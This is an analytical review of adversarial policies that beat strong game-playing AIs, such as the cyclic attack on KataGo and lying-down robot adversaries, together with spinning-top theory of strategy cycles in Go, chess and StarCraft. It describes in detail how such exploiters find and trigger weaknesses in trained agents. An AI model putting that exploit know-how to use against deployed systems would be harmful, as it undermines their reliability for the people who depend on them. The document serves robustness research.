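After about 220 million training steps, the adversary learned to let KataGo build one very large group with few liberties and to surround it with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and lose the whole group. This worked well against networks without search but hardly ever against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which could find a capture one or two moves ahead.

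From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly built loops, but it still struggled against KataGo when KataGo used search until nearly 500 million steps. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seem to need at least three moves between the point where KataGo can no longer prevent the capture and the capture itself. The adversary's later traps left that many moves more often, and its win rate rose sharply.

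The adversary therefore improved by finding traps that were harder for KataGo to detect. The samples show no sign that it learned to win through ordinary play. Against patched victims, each win the expert examined came from a single key capture that KataGo had misjudged.

### Measuring the adversaries against people

Tony Wang, a Go novice, played each finished adversary twice, once with each colour. The scores appear in *Human games*. Wang beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. He beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with 361 points.

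Four games by one of the researchers are thin evidence on their own, but Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks count down as players improve, from about 30 kyu for a complete beginner to 1 kyu, followed by the dan ranks. GNU Go, a free program that predates neural-network Go, ranks at about 10 or 11 kyu on the same server. The KataGo bot that Pelrine beat was ranked 9 dan.

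The adversary's KGS rank may be somewhat too low, because people can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits while the bot never adapts. But this effect would have to be very large for the adversary to be a strong player, and the novice's wins also suggest that it is weak.

Both tests have a more specific weakness. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and in these games the model was KataGo without search, which plays like a weak professional. The adversary's plans depend on that model's particular mistakes, such as leaving a loop undefended, and even a novice may defend the loop. The mismatch would matter little for most Go programs, because a plan that works against strong replies usually works against weak ones too.

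Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of human players would not have helped the adversary win many more games, since the adversary already does badly against versions of KataGo that it did not train on. They did not test this with a model of human play. An accurate model of the opponent made a large difference for the pass adversary against KataGo at 8 visits, but that opponent had the weakness the adversary exploits. With an accurate model of a person who defends the loop, the search would show that the trap fails, and the adversary would have to win by ordinary Go.

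### A skill fitted to one victim

The cyclic adversary also does badly against some weak versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, it beat the 2022 network playing without search every time and still did well against the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. But it did poorly against the very early checkpoint on which its curriculum had started. Early in its training, the adversary had quickly learned to beat that checkpoint, using an attack that worked badly on the two stronger ones.

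Based on the sampled games, the team's expert suggested that the early checkpoint plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead, including many it does not need, and that some of these happen to save the big group. The checkpoint probably judges the dangerous positions no better than its successors do. Human beginners often play the same way because they cannot tell when a defence is necessary. If this explanation is right, it may also partly explain why novices beat the adversary. A stronger player who trusts its judgement skips those moves to take points elsewhere, which gives the adversary a chance to capture the group.

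The cyclic adversary also beat other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, an open-source program trained much as KataGo was, and a slightly smaller share against ELF OpenGo. A 17-kyu player should never beat either program by ordinary play, so these wins show that both share KataGo's weakness. The low win rates show that the adversary's way of exploiting it was closely tuned to KataGo. Pelrine used the same idea but adjusted to the opponent, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

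Retraining the adversary against a new victim improves its results against that victim but can worsen them against earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues retrained it against newer KataGo networks, its win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits dropped from 97 to 56 per cent.

More search makes KataGo much stronger, but it does not make up for the adversaries' weaknesses. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and with more than that its results stayed level or got slightly worse. Extra visits did not help the pass adversary against KataGo at 8 visits either.

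The likely reason is that the adversary's simplified model of its victim leaves out KataGo's search. If the adversary mispredicts KataGo's replies, searching further ahead only produces longer plans based on the same error. Wang and colleagues found some direct support for this in 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before losing. The researchers replayed the five positions with the more compute-intensive search, which simulates KataGo's search as well as its network, and kept the adversary's budget at 600 visits. The adversary found the winning move in all five when it simulated enough visits for KataGo, from 10 in the easiest positions to 100,000 in the hardest.

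## How strong exploiters are in other games

The Go adversaries lose to novices, but the same team trained both against the same program. Researchers have also trained exploiters in other games. The evidence about these is less complete, because researchers report an exploiter's score against the agent it was trained to beat but often not its results against other opponents.

### Simulated robots

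The closest parallel to the Go adversaries is older and involves much weaker victims. Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps and was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing that. The victim played the runner. A normal blocker trained through self-play beat it in 47 per cent of games, while the adversary beat it in 86 per cent without ever standing up. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over although the adversary never touched it.

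The runner's network receives the positions of its opponent's joints, so the adversary might be winning through the input it gives the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a masked runner, which has the same network but always receives a typical starting position instead of the opponent's real one.

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the masked runner |
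|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent makes it worse at the ordinary game, but the masked runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. In Elo terms, the adversary is about 340 points better than the normal blocker against the unmasked runner and about 1,000 points worse against the masked one, so no single rating can describe its strength.

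This is evidence that the blocker is weak, but the evidence is limited because the game had only one independently trained runner, and the masked runner is a copy of it with one input disabled. Still, a blocker that lies on the floor and never touches its opponent has no obvious way to stop a competent runner.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary does not win simply because it looks strange, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games. The adversary never stood up in a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper either. Some of its success there required no skill, because the random and motionless opponents won between 30 and 50 per cent of games against some victims.

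Sumo wrestling is harder for an adversary because a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. Even these win rates may overstate the adversary's strength, because Gleave and colleagues changed the rules so that a robot that fell before its opponent had touched it lost instead of getting a draw.

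The attack was much less effective when four-legged robots wrestled. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, and they beat the original runner too. The new adversaries still lay on the ground, but they also tripped the runner, which is a crude form of blocking.

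### An AlphaZero copy in Go

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs they had trained with AlphaZero's method. The programs differed only in how their value heads learned. The stronger one won 76.75 per cent of their games against each other, a lead of 207 Elo points.

The trained opponent, called an approximate best response, searched ahead much as the Go adversaries did, using the victim's policy head to choose the victim's replies. It trained for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of AlphaZero's usual number. When both victims used 800 visits, it won roughly 20 per cent of games against the weaker program and 40 per cent against the stronger one. The stronger program was therefore more vulnerable to this attack, although a win rate below 50 per cent does not by itself prove that a program is exploitable.

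A curriculum made the attack much more effective. The responder first trained against a victim with one visit, then against victims with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues summarise the result as a win rate of around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues give separate figures of 90 per cent against the victim without search and 65 per cent against the victim at 800 visits, which they estimate plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

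Timbers and colleagues rated the victims but not the responder. Their strength comparisons include the open-source programs GNU Go and Pachi, and either would have been a suitable third opponent for the responder.

The win rates alone do not show whether the responder was weak. With 8 visits of search, KataGo's 2022 network gains about 325 rating points, enough to win 87 per cent of games against itself without search. A responder that searches could therefore win 90 per cent of games against a victim that does not, simply by playing ordinary Go. At 800 visits, a generally strong player would need a lead of only about 110 points to win 65 per cent.

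The responder is more likely to be weak because it learned only from games against its victim. But nobody has shown that it would lose to a player whom the victim beats, so this case can't count as an example of a weak exploiter.

### Poker and training towards equilibrium

Timbers and colleagues used the same method against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They rebuilt its 2016 version with files from its developer, Eric Jackson. Their responder could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, yet it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses 750 on average.

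An earlier method, local best response, looks only a short way ahead and judges positions with a simple poker rule. It won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the original Slumbot, depending on the bets it could make. When researchers made it always check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds, its winnings rose to about 4,000, probably because its short look-ahead is least reliable early in a hand.

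This player beat Slumbot heavily even though it never folded or raised in the first two rounds, which is poor poker. Its winnings against other programs would not show how strong it is, because the method calculates new play for each opponent. Timbers and colleagues give no results for their own responder to Slumbot against any other player. The best measurement of poker exploiters' overall strength is still the 2007 tournament by Johanson and colleagues, in which best responses lost 42 of 49 pairings with programs they had not targeted.

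Poker programs usually learn differently from Go programs. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program repeatedly plays itself and records, at each decision, how much more it would have won with each alternative action. It then chooses the actions with the largest recorded gains more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, so its exploitability shrinks towards zero.

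Timbers and colleagues tested their method against such strategies in small games where they could calculate the exact best response. They stopped a fast version of the algorithm after ten rounds, which left its strategies exploitable. Their method found between 95 and 99.9 per cent of what could be exploited. With more rounds, the amount any opponent could exploit approached zero.

Slumbot was also built with counterfactual regret minimisation, so the method does not guarantee that a program will be hard to exploit in a large game. Limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable a strategy is. No-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>160</sup>, so programs such as Slumbot solve a simplified version that allows fewer bet sizes and treats similar hands as the same. An exploiter can win in the situations that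 this simplification handles badly.

Timbers and colleagues also used Leduc hold'em to illustrate their proposal to judge a strategy by the training needed to beat it. A strategy from seven rounds of the same algorithm was about as exploitable as always folding (1.01 chips per hand versus 1), but the responder needed more training to exploit the algorithm's strategy.

### StarCraft II

DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar is a useful comparison because its developers deliberately trained exploiters and did not start them from scratch. In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each chooses one of three sides, called races.

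*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of agents that trained against one another for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every agent in the league. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The main agents then trained against frozen copies of the exploiters.

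All of these agents began as copies of a network trained to imitate human games. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, that network reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. When a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or its time ran out, a frozen copy of it joined the league as an opponent. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation network. Training also penalised agents for straying from the imitation network's choices.

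The final main agents were much stronger than that starting point, with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues did not enter the exploiters on Battle.net, so they have no published rating against people. The exploiters probably remained decent players, since they began well above average and were penalised for abandoning human habits. Vinyals and colleagues say only that the exploiters may find specialist strategies that other players could exploit in turn. DeepMind, quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, says they "take one for the team" instead of maximising their own win rate.

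Vinyals and colleagues also ran a tournament among all the players the league had produced. The main exploiters' results got worse as training went on, which the researchers took as evidence that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The tournament included only AlphaStar's own agents, so an exploiter that scored low in it could still score high against people. We also can't tell from the 70 per cent threshold how often the exploiters succeeded, because those that ran out of time before reaching it joined the league too.

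The Battle.net games also don't show whether human players could have learned to exploit AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and prepare a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that testing under these conditions does not measure exploitation under repeated play. They stopped one round of testing early because the anonymity had broken down after 50 games.

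### Dota 2

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days, partly to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

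OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of them. Its 99.4 per cent win rate counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had properly begun. It won about 99 per cent of the 4,117 games that teams finished.

Berner and colleagues do not give ratings for the 29 teams or describe how they won. Some teams won more than once, which suggests that they did not win by luck alone. But they may have been professionals playing well or amateurs who had found a trick, and the totals are consistent with both. The games show that people rarely beat OpenAI Five over four days of play, but they give very little evidence of how good the winning teams were.

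Rerun, a second agent from the same project, is a better example of a strong winner. OpenAI trained it from scratch through self-play after the public games, using the final version of the code and game. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. That is an Elo lead of at least 675 points, larger than the cyclic adversary's 620-point lead over KataGo.

Rerun was not trained specifically against OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues, who rated their agents against a pool of fixed opponents, judged it the more skilful of the two. It is therefore a strong opponent rather than an exploiter.

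Rerun also suggests that general strength doesn't always take more computation than exploitation. It used about 150 units of computation, against 770 for OpenAI Five (a unit is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). OpenAI Five had spent ten months adapting to changes in the game and in its own network, and Berner and colleagues found that it levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. In Go, KataGo likewise overtook ELF OpenGo after its first 513 V100 GPU-days of training. When an older program has trained inefficiently, a new one can overtake it with relatively little computation by playing better. Exploitation's advantage in computation is clearest against victims like the 2022 KataGo network, which had already been trained long and efficiently.

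### Comparing the games

| Game | Agent beaten | Winner | Result against that agent | Result against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner trained by self-play | Adversary | Won 86% | Won at most 1% against the masked runner |
| Go | AlphaZero copy, 800 visits | Approximate best response | Won 65% | Not published |
| Limit poker | Seven programs | Best response to each | Beat its target | Lost 42 of 49 pairings |
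| No-limit poker | Slumbot | Approximate best response | Won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand | Not published |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar's main agents | Exploiters in the league | Aimed for 70% | Began above 84% of ranked players, with no later rating against people |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 29 human teams | Won 42 of 7,257 games | Not published |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Won over 98% | Judged stronger overall |

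Outside the attacks on KataGo, only the robot and limit poker experiments directly show exploiters doing badly against other opponents. Weak exploiters therefore exist outside Go, but this evidence is too limited to show how common they are among all the opponents that could beat a strong agent, especially since published attacks are skewed towards weak winners.

Like the Go adversaries, the exploiters with demonstrated weaknesses had to beat only one opponent, and the robot adversaries also began with no skill. AlphaStar's exploiters began as competent players, and training kept pulling them back towards human play, so there is less reason to expect them to lose to beginners. The restricted responses in poker had a similar safeguard.

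An exploiter's overall strength also depends on the game's rules. A blocker in You Shall Not Pass can lie down without losing, so the adversary never needed to learn to stand. A player who falls in Sumo loses immediately, so the adversary had to stay upright, and it won less often. A StarCraft player who cannot run an economy or defend a base will usually lose before any trick can work. If this explanation is right, exploiters should be weakest in games that let a player neglect most skills until the decisive moment. Go allows this more than it appears to, because the cyclic adversary can give up most of the board and still win by capturing one group.

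Later work has added little about how strong exploiters are overall in large games. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search varied the starting positions of the players and the ball, divided the pitch into 160 areas, and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with a set of reference agents. It did not train an opponent to beat TiZero, so it does not show how strong such an opponent would be.

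Li and Huang's 2026 experiments measured both an exploiter's winnings and its own exploitability, but only in Leduc hold'em. In Go or StarCraft, matches against a few unrelated opponents would be a rough substitute for measuring exploitability and would take far less compute than training the exploiter.

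## The spinning-top picture of strategy space

Each strategy cycle described so far involves only a few players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a shape for the whole set of strategies a game allows, from perfect play down to losing on purpose.

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that if every possible way of playing Go were sorted by transitive strength, with the strongest strategies at the top, the result would look like a spinning top. The width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of about that strength. The shape is narrow at the top, because few strategies come close to perfect play. It is widest somewhere in the middle, where huge numbers of mediocre strategies each beat some rivals and lose to others, and it narrows again towards the strategies that lose to almost everything.

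If this picture is right, a strong enough player escapes most strategy cycles, and ratings become a good guide to who beats whom. That is hard to reconcile with a novice-level program beating KataGo.

### A strategy cycle longer than the list of Go positions

The theory starts from the fact that players can send messages through their moves. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information this way while a win and a loss are both still possible. One bit is a choice between two options, so a game is at least 3-bit communicative if each player can make three such choices early on without settling the result. Each player can then send any of eight messages.

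Their Theorem 1 concerns any table that lists a win, a draw or a loss for every pairing of 2<sup>*n*</sup> imaginary players, provided that one player's win is always the other's loss. The theorem states that every *n*-bit communicative game contains 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies whose results against one another match the table exactly.

The proof constructs the strategies:

1. Number the players and give every strategy a copy of the table.
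2. Each strategy uses its early moves to send its own number in binary.
3. Each strategy reads its opponent's number and looks up the result for that pairing.
4. The two strategies then play out a game with that result, which is possible because no outcome has been ruled out yet. If the table says that player 5 loses to player 2, player 5 loses on purpose.

Any table works, so we can choose one in which player 2 beats player 1, player 3 beats player 2, and so on, with player 1 beating the last player. The game then contains a strategy cycle of length 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

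Czarnecki and colleagues apply this to Go by leaving the centre point empty and dividing the other 360 points into two halves. Each player places stones only in its own half. Every group can reach an empty point in its own half or, once the half is full, the empty centre, so neither player captures any stones. A player has 180 points to choose from for its first stone, 179 for its second and so on, and the order in which it fills them is its message. The 180! possible orders amount to about 1,094 bits. Both players can still win or lose afterwards, because either can resign.

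Go therefore contains a strategy cycle of length at least 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. The cycle can have far more strategies than Go has possible positions (about 10<sup>172</sup>) because a strategy specifies a move for every position. By a similar argument, a ten-minute game of StarCraft or Dota is at least 36,000-bit communicative if players make 60 tiny movements a second and each carries one bit.

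These Go strategies are all weak. Each spends 180 moves filling in its own territory, and an ordinary opponent who ignored the code could invade and capture everything. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the spinning top, below players who try to win but above strategies that try to lose.

The theorem therefore shows that weak play contains immense strategy cycles, but leaves open whether strong play contains few. A plausible but unproven explanation for the narrow top is that strong opponents punish wasted moves, which leaves a strong strategy little room for arbitrary differences.

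A referee for *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (NeurIPS 2020) argued that its construction of long strategy cycles works in almost any game with enough moves, even if the results at the end are random, so such cycles cannot be what makes games interesting to people. In their reply, which NeurIPS published along with the reports, Czarnecki and colleagues agreed that many games have long cycles but answered that the spinning top also requires a transitive component. They also agreed to state that their findings may not carry over to strategic situations unlike the games they had in mind, which included StarCraft, soccer and Go.

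### Measuring the width

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to measure the width. The simplest case is what Czarnecki and colleagues call a layered game, whose strategies divide into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. From top to bottom, the layers first grow and then shrink.

Real games rarely divide so cleanly, because a weak strategy often beats one or two stronger ones. Nash clustering is a looser method that works on any table of results. It first finds an equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no strategy in the table beats on average. If there are several, it uses the most evenly spread one. The strategies in that mixture form the top cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until none are left.

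The six strategies below are a made-up example, small enough to cluster by hand.

| Strategy | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | none |
| B | C, E, F | A, D |
| C | D, E, F | A, B |
| D | B, F | A, C, E |
| E | D, F | A, B, C |
| F | none | A, B, C, D, E |

A beats every other strategy, so the equilibrium is to play A every time, and A forms the top cluster. Once A is removed, every remaining strategy loses to at least one other. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so playing each a third of the time breaks even against all three. Against E, this mixture wins with B and C and loses with D, for an average gain of a third of a point. Against F, it always wins. The equilibrium therefore uses B, C and D, which form the second cluster. E beats F, so E is the third cluster and F is the last.

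The cluster sizes from top to bottom are 1, 3, 1 and 1, which form a small spinning top. E is below D even though E beats D. This would be impossible in a layered game, where B, C, D and E would all have to share a layer.

The clusters are still ordered in a weaker sense. The mixture that defines a cluster is an equilibrium among the strategies left at that stage, so no mixture of strategies from a lower cluster can beat it on average.

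### Why self-play can go round in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues had already explained how such structure affects self-play in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). In its simplest form, self-play trains each new agent to beat the previous one. It relies on the new agent also beating all the earlier ones, which holds only if the game is close to transitive.

The six-strategy example shows how this can fail. Suppose training has reached D. The next agent only has to beat D, and E does. B then beats E, and D beats B. After three successful steps, training is back at D and has never found A.

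Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Disc game, in which an agent is a point inside a circle. An agent beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The margin is largest at a quarter turn and grows as the agents move away from the centre. The best response to any agent therefore lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from it. If self-play starts from a point on the rim and always finds the best response, the third new agent loses to the original, and the fourth is identical to the original.

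The remedy is to train against a population instead of a single opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that if the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher cluster.

To prove this, suppose the new strategy did not belong to a higher cluster. Then it was still in the table when the method computed the cluster that the population contains, so the cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against it. But the new strategy beats every member of the cluster, so it also beats the mixture, which is a contradiction.

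In the example, only A beats all of B, C and D, so a learner that trains against that whole cluster can only move up. Training against the whole cluster is sufficient but not necessary, since A is also the only strategy that beats both B and C. It is hard to do in a game the size of Go, because nobody can list the members of a cluster.

The theorem suggests that training needs the largest population at medium strength, where the clusters are largest. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that starting an agent higher up, through search or imitation of human games, for example, reduces the population it needs. AlphaStar used both imitation and a large league. AlphaZero had no league, but its search may have lifted it past the widest part early on. That would help explain why self-play has worked so well in Go, although Czarnecki and colleagues did not test this at that scale.

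Balduzzi and colleagues compared several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Blotto has many strategy cycles. For example, 5–5–0 beats 4–3–3, which beats 8–1–1, which beats 5–5–0.

Each method got the same number of calls to a learning algorithm that finds an approximate best response. The comparison then matched the methods in pairs, with each side playing the best mixture of its agents against the other's. Plain self-play, which keeps only its latest agent, did worst. Two methods did better by training each new agent against a mixture of the earlier ones, weighted either equally or by their equilibrium. The best method trained each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beat or tied, which made it more specialised.

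When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent self-play produced, self-play slightly outperformed both methods that used mixtures. Much of self-play's poor result in Blotto therefore came from throwing away old agents.

### What the sampled games looked like

Nobody can list all the strategies of even a modest game, so Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each game. They used minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes that both players choose their best moves, and Monte Carlo tree search, which KataGo also uses. They varied the depth of the minimax search and the number of passes in the tree search to get agents of many strengths. Some agents were designed to lose, which filled in the bottom of the picture.

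"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Hex, Quoridor, Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and StarCraft II, for which it used agents from AlphaStar's training. In most of the games, the Nash clusters were small at the top, larger in the middle and small again at the bottom. One NeurIPS referee remarked that the fitted curve matched 4-by-4 Quoridor closely but AlphaStar rather poorly.

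Games that theorists have invented or simplified looked different. In a game where Elo ratings predict every result exactly, each cluster contains one strategy and the picture is a thin vertical line. The Disc game has a lot of cycling but no transitive strength, so its picture has width but no height. Blotto also lacks the narrow top, because every way of dividing the coins can be beaten by another. Its players move once and at the same time, so they cannot exchange information before the result is settled.

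Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), two of whom worked on the earlier study, reanalysed the same tables in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. They split each table into parts that were wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, and checked which kind the largest part was. It was transitive for Go and AlphaStar, but cyclic for Blotto and for Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. This agrees with the earlier contrast between real and stylised games, although it comes from the same sampled agents.

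Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how large a population training needs. They kept a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a new one that beat the current population. Small populations cycled through strategies. Above a certain size, which differed between games, the cycling stopped and training reached the strongest strategies.

The narrow top in the real games is more than noise, because the Nash clusters of a large random table of wins and losses are widest at the top. The equilibrium of such a table uses about half of all the strategies, the next equilibrium uses about half of the remainder, and so on. The NeurIPS referees were divided about what the shape means. One suspected that a random table would produce the same bell curve, because most agents would beat about half of the others, but this does not hold for Nash clusters.

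But a game needs little structure to produce a spinning top. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues generated random games that combined differences in strength with a random cyclic part, and the shape appeared there too, so it may turn up in almost any game with both ingredients. Another referee found the shape unsurprising, since one would expect few excellent strategies, few terrible ones and many mediocre ones. The same referee objected to the agents that tried to lose, because nobody would build one in practice, and suggested a random player as the natural lower limit. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a borderline case, hoping it would prompt new ideas.

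### Human chess and Xiangqi

Computer agents may not cycle the way people do, so two groups looked for the spinning-top shape in human games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used more than a billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS.

Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band, rather than each player, as one strategy, because most pairs of players never meet. The result for two bands was the average score in games between their members, including games with either band as White. If two bands had no games on record, the researchers used the result that Elo ratings predict.

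Sanjaya and colleagues measured the width in two ways: by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of three-band strategy cycles that pass through each rating band. Both measures gave a spinning-top shape for Lichess games in every year from 2013 to 2020 and for FICS games in 2019. The top was widest at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are. They suggest that many people get stuck there because they meet many different styles and need an answer to each.

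They also repeated the population experiment with a slow learner, which started with the weakest bands and always added the weakest available band that beat the current population on average. Training reached the top if the population had 50 or more members, roughly the size of the largest Nash clusters. As Sanjaya and colleagues point out, Theorem 3 does not guarantee this. It guarantees improvement at the step when the population covers a cluster, but not that the population will cover another later. The theorem also requires the learner to beat every member of the population, whereas their learner had to beat the population only on average.

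The chess result is weaker evidence than you might expect from a billion games. A band averages over many players, which largely cancels out the differences in individual style that strategy cycles between players depend on. Neighbouring bands are also almost equally strong, so chance can decide which comes out ahead.

The method itself also narrows the ends of the picture. Elo predictions contain no strategy cycles, and they probably fill the most gaps at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. Counting three-way strategy cycles also narrows the ends, because a strategy that beats *w* others and loses to *l* can belong to at most *w* × *l* cycles. Among 1,001 strategies, one that beats half of the others can belong to up to 250,000 cycles, one that beats 990 can belong to up to 9,900, and one that beats everyone cannot belong to any. The counts must therefore fall towards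 the ends in any game. The Nash clusters are better evidence because they have no such limit.

The link with players getting stuck is also doubtful. Lichess starts every new account at 1500, which is enough to explain why many players are near that rating.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using just over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK. It also found the largest clusters at middle ratings. With so few games, the Elo predictions must have filled a larger share of the table, so the problems with the chess study are more serious here.

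Li and colleagues also looked for strategy cycles in self-play. They trained a Xiangqi program by AlphaZero's method and reported that three successive versions formed a cycle. The first version beat the second in 62 per cent of games, and the second beat the third in 54 per cent. They give the remaining figure, 63 per cent, as the second version's win rate against the first, which contradicts the 62 per cent. It is presumably the third version's win rate against the first.

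Each pairing had at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, equal players could easily produce a 54 per cent win rate by chance. The example suggests, but does not establish, that self-play cycles in Xiangqi.

Li and colleagues trained their program, JiangJun, against an equilibrium mixture of its earlier versions. It beat the ordinary AlphaZero-style program in more than 85 per cent of games. As a rough measure of exploitability, they then trained an opponent specifically against each program. These opponents won 25.5 per cent of games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.4 per cent against JiangJun. The gap could reflect JiangJun's general strength as much as its training against a population, because a stronger program is harder for any opponent to beat.

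Bertrand and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by using individual players instead of rating bands. They took 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, and kept only pairs who had played each other many times. When they required more than 80 games per pair, the largest part of the table was entirely transitive. They also analysed 1.7 million games from StarCraft II tournaments, which looked less transitive than chess even when they required more than 200 games per pair.

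The chess finding is consistent with a narrow top, at least among people playing ordinary chess against one another. It doesn't cover the middle of the picture, because Bertrand and colleagues excluded players rated below 2200.

### What the samples leave out

All these tests measure the shape of a sample of strategies, and a sample can make the top look narrower than it is. Balduzzi and colleagues warned about this a year before the spinning-top paper. For example, a researcher who observes only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Any strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the sample.

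The risk is greater if the agents resemble one another. Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game agents differed mainly in how far they searched and in whether they tried to win or lose. Two agents that search in the same way probably overlook similar things, so neither is likely to be good at exploiting the other's oversights.

The boards were also tiny. A 3-by-3 Go board has nine points, so a modest search can reach the end of the game. The strongest agents there may well play perfectly, and a perfect player has no weakness to exploit. The cyclic attack could not arise on such a board, because a loop of stones would fill every point except the centre.

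Most importantly, no sample contained an opponent trained to exploit the strongest agent in it. The board-game agents did not train against any opponent. AlphaStar's league included exploiters, but they targeted main agents that were still learning to resist them.

A single opponent of this kind can greatly change the clusters. Suppose the example above had a seventh strategy, X, that beats A but loses to all the others. X would come near the bottom of any ordinary ranking, with one win in six pairings, but A would no longer be unbeaten. In the new equilibrium, A and X each have probability 1/3, and B, C and D each have probability 1/9. These five strategies form the top cluster, with E and F below them, so the cluster sizes change from 1, 3, 1 and 1 to 5, 1 and 1.

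## Whether the Go results fit the spinning top

The cyclic adversary corresponds to X in that example, since it beats the strongest player in the table and loses to much weaker ones. Wang and colleagues recognized that this conflicts with the spinning top. If Go becomes more transitive as skill rises, strategy cycles might trouble self-play early in training, but matches involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, which the adversary's results contradict.

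### KataGo and a novice in one layer

If Go were strictly layered, no player could lose to one from a lower layer. The adversary beats KataGo, the novice beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the novice, so none of the three could be in a lower layer than the player it beats. This is possible only if all the members of such a cycle share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice.

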